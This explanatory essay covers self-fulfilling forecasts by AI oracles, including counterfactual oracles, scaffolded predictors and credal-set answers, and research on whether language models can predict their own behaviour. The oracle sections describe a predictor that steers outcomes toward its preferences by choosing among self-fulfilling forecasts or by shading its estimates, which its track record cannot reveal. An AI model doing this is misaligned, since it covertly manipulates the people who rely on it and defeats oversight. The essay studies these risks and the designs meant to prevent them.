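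The two results must be independent. If something the model doesn't know, such as an overnight policy change, affects both runs, part of the variance returns, along with some of the incentive to steer. A model that understands its own decisions poorly can still reduce its expected penalty by making simpler decisions, which are easier to forecast correctly.

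## Choosing among several forecasts that would all come true

In an example from Heitzig, a founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct once published. The system is an oracle, meaning that it only answers questions, but the number it reports will still largely determine whether the company survives.

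All three forecasts are fixed points, so accuracy can't decide between them. A scoring rule barely helps, because the expected Brier loss of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for 0.8 but 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. Probable failure and probable success therefore tie exactly, and something else has to break the tie, such as where a search happens to start or an accident of training. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to break ties in favour of outcomes it prefers. People couldn't detect this from its track record, because its forecasts would be correct either way.

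### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made this worry widely known among AI safety researchers. It is about a general prediction machine that might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, although its makers only want it to predict.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine needn't have any special awareness of itself. Its model of the world may include a prediction machine as just another object. The machine would then have no reason to look for answers that come true because it gives them. The post offered $100 for a clear account of what could still go wrong, and commenters supplied several.

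Lukas Finnveden answered that it depends on the training. If the machine learns from a fixed set of past cases, its predictions can't affect the data. If developers score its predictions against what happens after it makes them, versions that find fixed points score better, so training favours them whether or not anyone intended it. John_Maxwell accepted this but regarded such training as closer to reinforcement learning than to the design in the post.

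Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that has no model of its own influence and still ends up at a fixed point. Each round has outcome A or B. The predictor estimates how often A occurs, assumes that its predictions have no effect, and predicts A with that probability. But B always happens after a prediction of B, while A happens only 99% of the time after a prediction of A. A therefore happens slightly less often than the predictor expects, so its estimate falls, and in the limit it always predicts B. With these numbers, the expected share of As after n rounds shrinks roughly as n^−0.01, so halving it takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds. If A followed only half of the predictions of A, four times as many rounds would be enough.

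The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut. Suppose the machine has a crude theory that the metal box on the desk, which is in fact the machine itself, makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on what the box tells them. Following its theory, the machine works out which answers would come true and reports the one that leads to the most paperclips. This is a low probability, since people who distrust digital storage buy paper. The answer comes true and the theory about the box holds, so no forecasting error ever corrects the theory. This happens even though the machine hasn't identified itself as the box and doesn't have the goal of making paperclips.

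### A correct forecast can be far from the original outcome

Even when only one forecast would come true, it may have little to do with what would have happened without a forecast. In Stuart Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the recipient to predict the amount before handing it over. The donor then gives £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of zero, so the only accurate prediction is £0, whatever the original cheque was worth. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000, again regardless of the original cheque.

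The donor's reaction function has a slope of 1, and slopes near 1 have a similar effect. If f(p) = 0.005 + 0.99p, the fixed point is 0.5. Raising the constant from 0.005 to 0.006 moves the fixed point to 0.6.

Tolerating small errors doesn't help. If the recipient only has to be right to within £1, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 is acceptable, and we still need a way to choose among them.

Armstrong concedes that donations are rarely so sensitive to predictions. The danger seems greater when a forecast suggests a new course of action. Suppose a company with a yearly profit of $100,000 asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI answers zero, the owner may conclude that the business is doomed and close it. If the AI answers $10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much and put everything into it. Either forecast could come true, and an AI that learns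 from such episodes could gradually get better at finding self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

One response is to ask only about a world in which the answer has no readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system that answers such questions a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
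2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the outcome expected when its answer goes unread. Since a hidden answer can't affect the outcome, f is constant in those cases and only one forecast is correct. The oracle also gains nothing by manipulating its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the world where people read the answer doesn't affect the oracle's reward.

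Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When people saw it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast:

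| Forecast | Profit after publication |
|---|---|
| 6 (the counterfactual answer) | 7.8 |
| 10.5 (the fixed point) | 10.5 |

If the 26 companies come up equally often, a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle has a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts.

The method has other drawbacks. If the system hides 1% of answers, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The system must also be able to determine the correct answer when nobody reads the oracle's answer. For example, "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if doctors test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

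People must also behave normally when an answer is hidden. If they immediately ask a second oracle, the first may predict how they will react to the second one's answer. Independent oracles for the founder and her investors would create a similar problem, because one answer could be hidden while people read the other. The company could score the oracles only when both answers are hidden, but if each is hidden independently 1% of the time, that happens about once in 10,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is erased only in the model the oracle uses to choose it. No real answers go missing, but the method then depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads the answer.

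Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that must choose its answer from a short list of safe ones, and people always read the answer. The list limits how far the oracle can steer people, but several answers on it could still each come true if given. They warn against asking it questions where naming an unlikely option would make that option likely.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. The founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it was false from the start. In Heitzig's example, the startup would succeed with probability 0.4 without a forecast, so the counterfactual answer is 0.4. Once she and her investors have read that answer, the probability falls to 0.31.

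For warnings, however, people often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that someone who asks about future risks wants self-defeating predictions. If an oracle foresees that a bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it, the city needs to hear about the collapse, even though the repair will make the forecast false. An oracle limited to fixed points could not answer yes or no, because a forecast of collapse would prompt the repair, while a forecast of safety would leave the bridge unrepaired and it would collapse.

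Heitzig's objection is therefore about relevance. The 0.4 forecast is true of a world where nobody reads it, and it may be very useful to a reader who can act on the difference between that world and the actual one. It is less useful to an investor who wants to know the startup's chances now that everyone has seen the forecast.

### Letting a separate rule choose

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow for several correct forecasts but don't let the trained system choose between them. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, combines a trained predictor with a scaffold, program code that selects what to release.

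The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers must not reward it, or choose between saved versions of it, based on what its answers cause or would cause after release. They can include those outcomes in a later predictor's dataset, but only as ordinary observations.

The predictor treats a released answer as an intervention. The scaffold can query it for the probability that the startup will succeed if the forecast q is released. The predictor returns an estimate of f(q), and each q has only one correct answer. The scaffold then looks for values of q that equal the predictor's estimate. If it finds several, it chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit, and if it finds none, it can release the q that comes closest to the predictor's estimate for that q.

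For the startup, a scaffold instructed to prefer the forecast with the lowest risk of failure would release 0.9. The forecast still steers the company, but people wrote the rule that selected it, and others can inspect that rule. This seems appropriate, since *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that predictions that steer the world place new responsibilities on developers, deployers and regulators.

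Some rules could return the choice to the predictor. One permitted rule picks the forecast that most closely matches its own predicted result. All three of the startup's fixed points match exactly, so if the scaffold compares them using slightly inaccurate estimates, the predictor's errors determine which one it releases. An error of 0.001 at 0.1 and 0.002 at 0.9 would be enough to make the scaffold release 0.1 rather than 0.9. A rule based on predicted harm also depends on the predictor's estimates.

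Bengio and colleagues illustrate what their training condition rules out with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of moving up equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor that could choose freely among them could gradually move the number towards any target. The formal condition requires the predictor to treat futures alike if the prior doesn't distinguish them. If it makes upward moves more likely than not at 5, it must make downward moves just as likely at −5. It therefore can't steer the number towards 10 from both sides, although it could still steer it towards 0. A trained predictor only approximates the ideal one, which satisfies the condition exactly.

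The main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much even though the scaffold withholds answers it predicts to be harmful. This probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that both are small, because causing the harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Neither can be computed directly in practice.

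The argument is weakest when several forecasts would each come true. It covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, but one published number could start a bank run. In such cases, protection depends mainly on the scaffold's rule and on accurate estimates of harm. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, several such predictors influencing one another, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

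### Reporting a set

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a credal set (a set of probabilities), using a rule fixed in advance that leaves the oracle no choice about what to report. Let C be the reported set and f(C) the probability of success once people have read it. The empty set, ∅, means the oracle declines to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline probability of success, which is 0.4 for the startup.

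Requiring f(C) to be one of the values in C is too weak, because the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes. Requiring the smallest set that passes still doesn't single out one set, since {0.1} and {0.9} both pass and neither contains the other.

Listing all the fixed points fails for a different reason. In Heitzig's example, the founder reacts to the midpoint of the reported range, but a wide range unsettles her and pulls the result towards 0.4. With midpoint m and width w, the probability of success is

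f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where g(p) is the result of reporting the single number p. If the oracle reports {0.1, 0.8, 0.9}, the midpoint is 0.5, the width is 0.8 and the result is about 0.41, which isn't on the list.

Readers may also narrow a set down. Someone who reads "0.1 to 0.9" may decide to believe 0.9 and act accordingly. Heitzig therefore requires strong self-consistency, which means that the set C must contain every probability that can result when readers adopt all, part or none of it, and no other probabilities.

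### Why a smallest consistent set exists

For any set C, let F(C) be the set of results f(C′) for every subset C′ of C. Strong self-consistency means that F(C) = C. A larger set has more subsets, so enlarging C can only enlarge F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a monotone rule has a least fixed point. The proof is short:

1. Call C safe if F(C) lies inside C. The full range from 0 to 1 is safe. Let L contain the values that belong to every safe set.
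2. L lies inside every safe set C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. F(L) therefore lies inside every safe set, and hence inside L.
3. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is safe too. L must therefore lie inside F(L).
4. Hence F(L) = L. Every other fixed point is also safe, so it contains L.

L can't be empty, because F(L) always includes the baseline. If the forecast is sealed and the probability is 0.7 whatever the oracle reports, L is {0.7}.

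The proof doesn't need f to be continuous, so the method works even when no single forecast is correct. For example, suppose the run approves exactly when the forecast is at most one half. Suppose also that it approves when given no forecast, so the baseline is 1, and that it uses the midpoint of a set as the forecast. Reporting 1 leads to rejection, so the set must also include 0. Every subset of {0, 1} leads to either 0 or 1, so the oracle's answer is {0, 1}, which is correct but gives the customer almost no information.

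### The startup worked through

To find the least set, the oracle can start from the empty answer and apply F repeatedly. The first round gives {0.40}, the baseline. The second adds 0.31, the result of reporting 0.40. The third round considers every subset of {0.31, 0.40}:

| What readers adopt | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.31 | 0.23 |
| both | 0.27 |

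The set is now {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40}. Each finite round produces a finite set, but the values may approach a limit such as 0.1 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore restricts answers to sets that include their limits. If f is continuous, adding the limits to the results of all the finite rounds completes the process.

In a numerical calculation, the least answer covers the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It contains the fixed point 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. Because the fixed point 0.8 is unstable, repeated forecasts that start below it move down to 0.1, including those that start at the baseline of 0.4.

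An even-handed variant starts from the baseline and all three fixed points instead of the empty answer. It gives every value from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

The scattered points come from the founder's dislike of ambiguity. If she didn't mind it, her reaction to a set would always lie within the range of her reactions to its members. In that case, if the answer must be an interval and g is continuous and never decreases, the least answer runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated forecasting reaches from there. Here the forecasts are 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and so on, approaching 0.10, so the oracle reports 0.1 to 0.4.

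### Comparison with Kripke's least fixed point

Kripke's procedure for truth also applies a monotone rule from an empty start until it reaches the least fixed point.

But the least fixed point is the weakest answer in Kripke's procedure and the strongest in Heitzig's. Kripke's procedure adds truth values as it goes, so its least fixed point assigns them to the fewest sentences. Heitzig's procedure adds possible probabilities, so its least fixed point contains the fewest and therefore rules out more than any other strongly self-consistent set.

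The difference shows in the conforming run, where any single probability is a correct forecast. Similarly, either truth value is consistent for the truth-teller ("This sentence is true"), and Kripke leaves it unsettled. If the run approves half the time without a forecast, Heitzig's least answer is {0.5}, a precise number that depends entirely on that baseline rate. The even-handed variant gives every probability from 0 to 1, which seems closer to Kripke's refusal to choose.

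### What happens once people read the answer

These rules have very different effects on the startup. The figures below assume that readers act on the midpoint of an interval and don't mind ambiguity:

| Rule | Answer | Probability of success after reading |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | none | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scaffold that prefers success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Least interval | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.18 |
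| Even-handed interval | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.42 |

The least interval leaves the oracle no choice, but it more than halves the startup's chances. Heitzig aims to remove the oracle's discretion and accepts that its answers will influence people, though the founder might reasonably care more about that influence. The even-handed interval does little harm, but it is too wide to help an investor decide.

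The oracle can also regain some discretion through its estimates. Suppose the baseline is close to 0.8, the unstable fixed point. If the oracle estimates it at 0.79, the least interval is 0.10 to 0.79, and the startup succeeds with probability 0.35 after people read the interval. If the oracle estimates it at 0.81, the interval is 0.81 to 0.90 and the probability is 0.86. An oracle able to shade its estimate by two percentage points could therefore choose between probable failure and probable success.

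### Reactions to forecasts that nobody makes

All these rules except the counterfactual one require the oracle to estimate how people would react to forecasts it may never release. It observes an outcome only for the forecast it releases. If it wrongly believes that a forecast of 0.9 would lead to a probability of 0.7, it won't count 0.9 as a fixed point, so it may never release that forecast or discover the mistake.

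The counterfactual oracle avoids this difficulty because it needs only the outcome when nobody reads the answer, which the hidden cases supply. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This could teach the predictor the general pattern, but the pattern might not carry over to investors or depositors. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict reactions, using a training signal that doesn't depend on which fixed point the search selects, but lists how to estimate unobserved reactions as an open question. The interval rule needs less information than the general version because, under its assumptions, the oracle needs only the baseline and the reactions to single numbers.

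The company can estimate f for the refund model by testing copies before it releases anything. If several forecasts would come true, the company can openly choose one, or keep the forecast out of the prompt so that the decision depends on the request. A newspaper can't test its readers' reactions to a bank-run forecast this way. It seems safer for the newspaper's AI to report the risk of a run assuming no forecast is published, state that assumption, and leave any choice among self-fulfilling forecasts to people who will be accountable for the result.

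## What self-prediction tests measure in language models

In most tests of self-prediction, researchers show a model a prompt in one conversation and ask how it would answer. In a fresh conversation, they give the model the prompt and compare its answer with the prediction. For the refund model, they would ask "Would you approve this request?" in one conversation and submit the request in another.

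The fresh conversation doesn't contain the forecast, so the forecast is sealed. These tests therefore measure how much a model knows about its own behaviour. They don't measure whether it can find a fixed point, choose among several or notice that none exists. (Bae's experiments on phantom paradoxes did involve circular claims, but the claims weren't about the model's own outputs.)

High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model can predict its own decisions. If the refund model approves 95% of requests, it can forecast approval every time and be right 95% of the time without identifying any request it will reject. Researchers therefore compare forecasts with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. A model may beat this baseline without using any information specific to itself. Almost any model would approve a small refund with a valid receipt, so almost any model could forecast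 that decision. Much of the work since 2024 tries to separate forecasts like this one from forecasts that depend on information only the model itself has.

### Comparison with a second model

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. In one task, Predict Tokens, a model predicts part of its own output. In another, two decision rules apply equally well to a situation, and the model has to say which one it would follow. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that every model tested did only marginally better than chance on the decision-rule task.

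Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, added a comparison with a second model. They asked about properties of an answer, such as:

- What would the second character of your output be?
- Would your output be an even or an odd number?
- Would you choose the option that brings more wealth?

A model asked to predict its whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just respond to the prompt. To name only the second character of its answer, it has to work out something about an answer that it doesn't write down. The models had to reply without first writing out any reasoning.

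Before training, they did about as well as the most-common-answer baseline. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same number and mix of examples of that model's behaviour:

| Model whose behaviour is forecast | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
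|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama 70B each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one of them being the better forecaster. When Binder and colleagues varied the size of the training set, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama 70B levelled off at about 35%, so more data didn't close the gap either. For the older GPT-3.5, however, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

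The trained models had also learned something about how likely their different answers were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should forecast "a" as the second character with probability 0.7. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, with no probabilities. Yet on a similar task not in the training data, Llama 70B's calibration error fell from 23.0 to 8.7. After the same kind of training, GPT-4o's error when forecasting Llama 70B was 21.3. The effect for Llama 70B was weaker on other properties.

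Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself follow a change in its behaviour. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples included no questions about the model's own behaviour, but training on them also changed its answers to other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

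The models failed when the prediction depended on a long output, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues speculate that a model internally computes the beginning of its answer and then extracts the property it was asked about. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally compute "Fuji" and report the second letter, "u". This could work for a word or two, but the main character's name may depend on dozens of earlier tokens that the model hasn't generated.

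An earlier version of the paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), also reports that a model was no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway its own answers. Training in self-prediction improved results on Predict Tokens but did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge.

### Forecasts by untrained models

Ezra and colleagues tested 15 models without training them to forecast. The Self-Execution Benchmark has three parts, and random guessing scores 50% on each:

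| What the model forecasts | What the forecast is compared with | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several words it would include in a list of five associations | The list it writes in another session | Best model (o4-mini): 63% |
| Whether it would answer a request or decline | Its response to the request, for about 1,000 requests | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 32% |
| Which of four exam questions it would find harder | Whether it answers correctly, then how many tokens it uses | Larger models about 70%, smaller ones about 60% |

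Even the 63% may be less impressive than it looks. Most of the words offered weren't in the models' lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50%. The models instead answered "yes" far too often.

Gemini's 32% is well below chance, which points to a systematic error. Nearly all the models erred in the same direction, forecasting a refusal and then answering more often than the reverse. Each model also judged whether its own response counted as an answer, so some mismatches may be errors in that judgement rather than in the forecast.

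General ability didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models on ordinary benchmarks but averaged 50% over the three tests, while the far smaller Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%. These models are now old. Ezra and colleagues didn't check whether other models could have made the same forecasts.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) did make that check, again without training the models to forecast. Two of the four tasks in its Introspect-Bench are forecasts. In one, the model predicts the word at a given position in its response, from the first to the tenth. In the other, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. The remaining two tasks require the model to work backward from existing text. In one, it sees one of its responses and picks out which of five similar questions produced it. In the other, it tries to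 recover a secret word from clues that another copy of itself wrote.

Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If models had no advantage in predicting themselves, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021).

The result on the dilemmas was more surprising. When GPT-5.2 had to predict immediately, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the choices it made when told to pick a side at once. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its own long-term behaviour.

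Another possible explanation is that asking for a forecast just makes the model consider the dilemma more carefully. When the researchers looked inside a different model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a forecast spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis. If this explanation is right, asking what some other careful reasoner would choose might work equally well.

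### The same question about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran this kind of control on a large scale, using nine behavioural evaluations, including tests for demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. The twelve model entries came from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning on and off.

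The models had to forecast rates instead of single answers. In the test of giving in, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each of 23 exam subjects, and the model forecast the rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between forecast and measured rates. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if they are unrelated or if the model gives the same forecast for every subject. Forecasts that are all 10 points too low can still score 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where the measured behaviour was too noisy or too uniform for a meaningful correlation.

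| Forecast | Information given | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model about itself | Its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
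| The model about capable AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | No forecast needed | +0.53 |

The models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves (+0.28 versus +0.24, a difference within the margin of error), so the +0.24 is not good evidence of self-knowledge. They apparently worked out from the test items how an AI assistant would tend to respond, and gave that as their forecast of themselves.

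The +0.35 may partly reflect averaging, which cancels some of the errors in individual forecasts. An average can therefore beat a model's own forecast even if no other single model predicts it better than it predicts itself. A fairer comparison scores each model's forecasts separately against its own behaviour and that of other models. These forecasts correlated at +0.27 with the forecaster's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of only +0.02.

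Perhaps the models behave so similarly that there is little to know that is specific to any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model. The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. It was about three quarters for demographic bias, but the models still scored +0.26 whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents in general. The share was highest, at up to 97%, when a model acted as an airline's customer-service agent under pressure to break the rules. That test is less conclusive, because the model saw only the opening of a long interaction before predicting its behaviour.

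A small amount of self-knowledge may remain. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, forecasts based on the exact items still correlated at +0.12 with the model's own behaviour. They caution that the correlation could also reflect general skill at reading the items.

Mentioning the model did affect the level of the forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, forecasts from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model than when it was about AI agents in general. With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, forecasts were higher when the question was about the model. This seems to be partly because models answer "would you?" as if it were a question about policy. In a follow-up experiment, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly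 zero, compared with 49% when the only change was to ask about AI agents in general.

A company that asks its refund model how often it would approve a fraudulent claim should not be reassured if the model answers "never". Frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller models did, although the margin of error is wide enough that the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

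### Forecasting the effect of a changed prompt

Of these tests, those that have a model predict how editing a prompt would change its answer come closest to testing whether the model knows its own reaction function, because adding a forecast to a later prompt is one such edit.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes several questions of this kind among its nine types of task. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. When a short misleading statement was added to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini did so in all ten. When asked beforehand, both models said the edit would not change their final answer.

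This example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. The overall scores measure how much better a model does than a rule based only on how often each outcome occurs. Current models did better than that rule but were far from perfect. When predicting whether an edit would change the answer, some smaller models beat the rule by more than several frontier models did.

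In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for edits to realistic prompts that would change a model's response. Most of the prompts came from real user conversations. An investigating model searched for odd behaviour and then tested possible causes. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". Each such result yields a question with a known answer, such as "If the parameters had other names, would your description change?"

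A company could test a model's knowledge of f in the same way. The edit would add a line such as "The forecast is that you will approve this request with probability 0.8", and the model would have to say how that line changes its chance of approving. A model that can't tell how a false remark will affect its arithmetic may well misjudge this too. If so, it could get the wrong forecast when it solves f(p) = p with its own estimate of f, even if its algebra is correct.

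### The dispute over privileged access

A model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that an outside observer couldn't learn from records of its behaviour. Binder and colleagues took their comparison with a second model as evidence of privileged access.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that the two models in such a comparison may be very different. Llama 70B might predict its own outputs better than GPT-4o predicts them only because GPT-4o works differently. If so, a model very similar to Llama 70B would predict them just as well.

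To test this, they needed near-twins. They took 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and gave them pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they measured two things:

1. how much more probable the model's internal calculations made one sentence than the other;
2. how strongly the model favoured that sentence when asked which was better English.

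A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-twin, whereas privileged access should have produced a better match. The more similar two models were, the better one's stated preferences predicted the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

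This is a better control for similarity than Binder and colleagues used, but the questions are less suitable. A model can judge which sentence is better English from what it has learned about grammar, without considering what it would write itself. It could therefore fail this test and still be able to forecast its own output when asked to.

Binder and colleagues' experiment with changed behaviour doesn't settle the matter. The versions of GPT-4o before and after the extra training are very similar overall, but the experiment compared them on prompts where their answers differed, so they weren't similar on the prompts that were used.

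On Lindsey's interpretation, which fits both sets of results, models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have access to their own learned abstractions. But these experiments don't show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information. On this view, a model forecasting the second letter draws on the same associations that lead it from "Mount" to "Fuji". Another model with the same associations would make the same forecast, which is what Song and colleagues found. Much of the disagreement is then about whether this counts as introspection.

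Newer results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped a separate predictor more than explanations from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage might come from the model seeing its own reasoning, but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first. Every comparison was with a different family, so a similar model's explanations might have helped just as much.

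Models had no consistent advantage in predicting how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models to predict these effects, and Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-prediction.

Blandfort and Pawar found a pattern that supports Lindsey's reading. They showed models some exam questions and asked how well another model, identified by name, would do on them. The forecasts correlated at +0.28 with the forecaster's own results and at only +0.21 with those of the named model. Reading a question seems to set off the model's own attempt to answer it, and this affects the forecast even when the question is about someone else. (The pattern comes from data they had used to choose their settings, and a related self-advantage disappeared in the final test.)

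Models therefore seem likely to have weak access to their own future answers. At least when the answer is short, a model can base its forecast on the processing that would produce the answer. This gives it an advantage in predicting its own answers over models that process the prompt differently, but it may have no separate knowledge of itself.

### Do the results conflict?

Binder and colleagues found a self-advantage of 13 to 17 percentage points for their two main models, while Blandfort and Pawar found almost none. One difference is that the first study had models forecast single answers and the second had them forecast rates. The refund model could reach its decision on request 17 internally while reading the question. But its approval rate for requests without a receipt depends on thousands of decisions, and no single computation contains them all. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this explanation,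 and they found that training models to forecast single answers left their forecasts of rates about as weak as before.

But this can't be the whole explanation. When Blandfort and Pawar supplied the exact items, they had the model forecast each one separately and averaged up to twenty of these forecasts to predict a rate. The self-advantage was still close to zero.

Training probably matters more. Binder and colleagues found a large advantage after training models in self-prediction on 30,000 examples. Without that training, their models barely beat the baseline, if at all. Blandfort and Pawar's main results are all for models without such training, and for those models the two studies largely agree.

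Naphade and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because they found a self-advantage without training. They deliberately chose open-ended tasks on which models give different answers, so there was a lot to know about each model, whereas with exam accuracy there was almost nothing. Song and colleagues' objection also applies here, because Naphade and colleagues compared each model with a range of other models rather than with a very similar one.

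The studies also differ in whether the model may reason before forecasting. If it may, it can write out an answer to the prompt and read off the second character, so the test mostly measures whether the model gives the same answer in both conversations. This is why Binder and colleagues and Naphade and colleagues forbade it. Blandfort and Pawar allowed reasoning in some runs. Two of the three frontier models then made better forecasts from the exact items, but forecasts about AI agents in general improved as well. Reasoning seems to help a model work out what an AI would do, which is still useful to anyone who only wants an accurate forecast.

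### Forecasts of one's own success

A company may care more about whether its model will answer correctly than about what the model will say. To predict whether it will be correct, a model combines a guess about its own answer with a judgement about the correct one. The judgement is harder, because a model that could tell its answer was wrong would often have given a different one.

Blandfort and Pawar's figures for exam accuracy show how little of this is self-knowledge:

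| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's accuracy by subject |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.06 |
| The model about itself, with the questions | +0.43 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the questions | +0.40 |
| How well other models actually did | +0.83 |

Models predicted their accuracy much better when they could see the questions, because they could then judge how hard the questions were. They still overestimated it by 7 percentage points on average. A model had almost no advantage in predicting its own accuracy, so looking at where existing models struggle is a much better way to find out where a new model will struggle than asking the new model.

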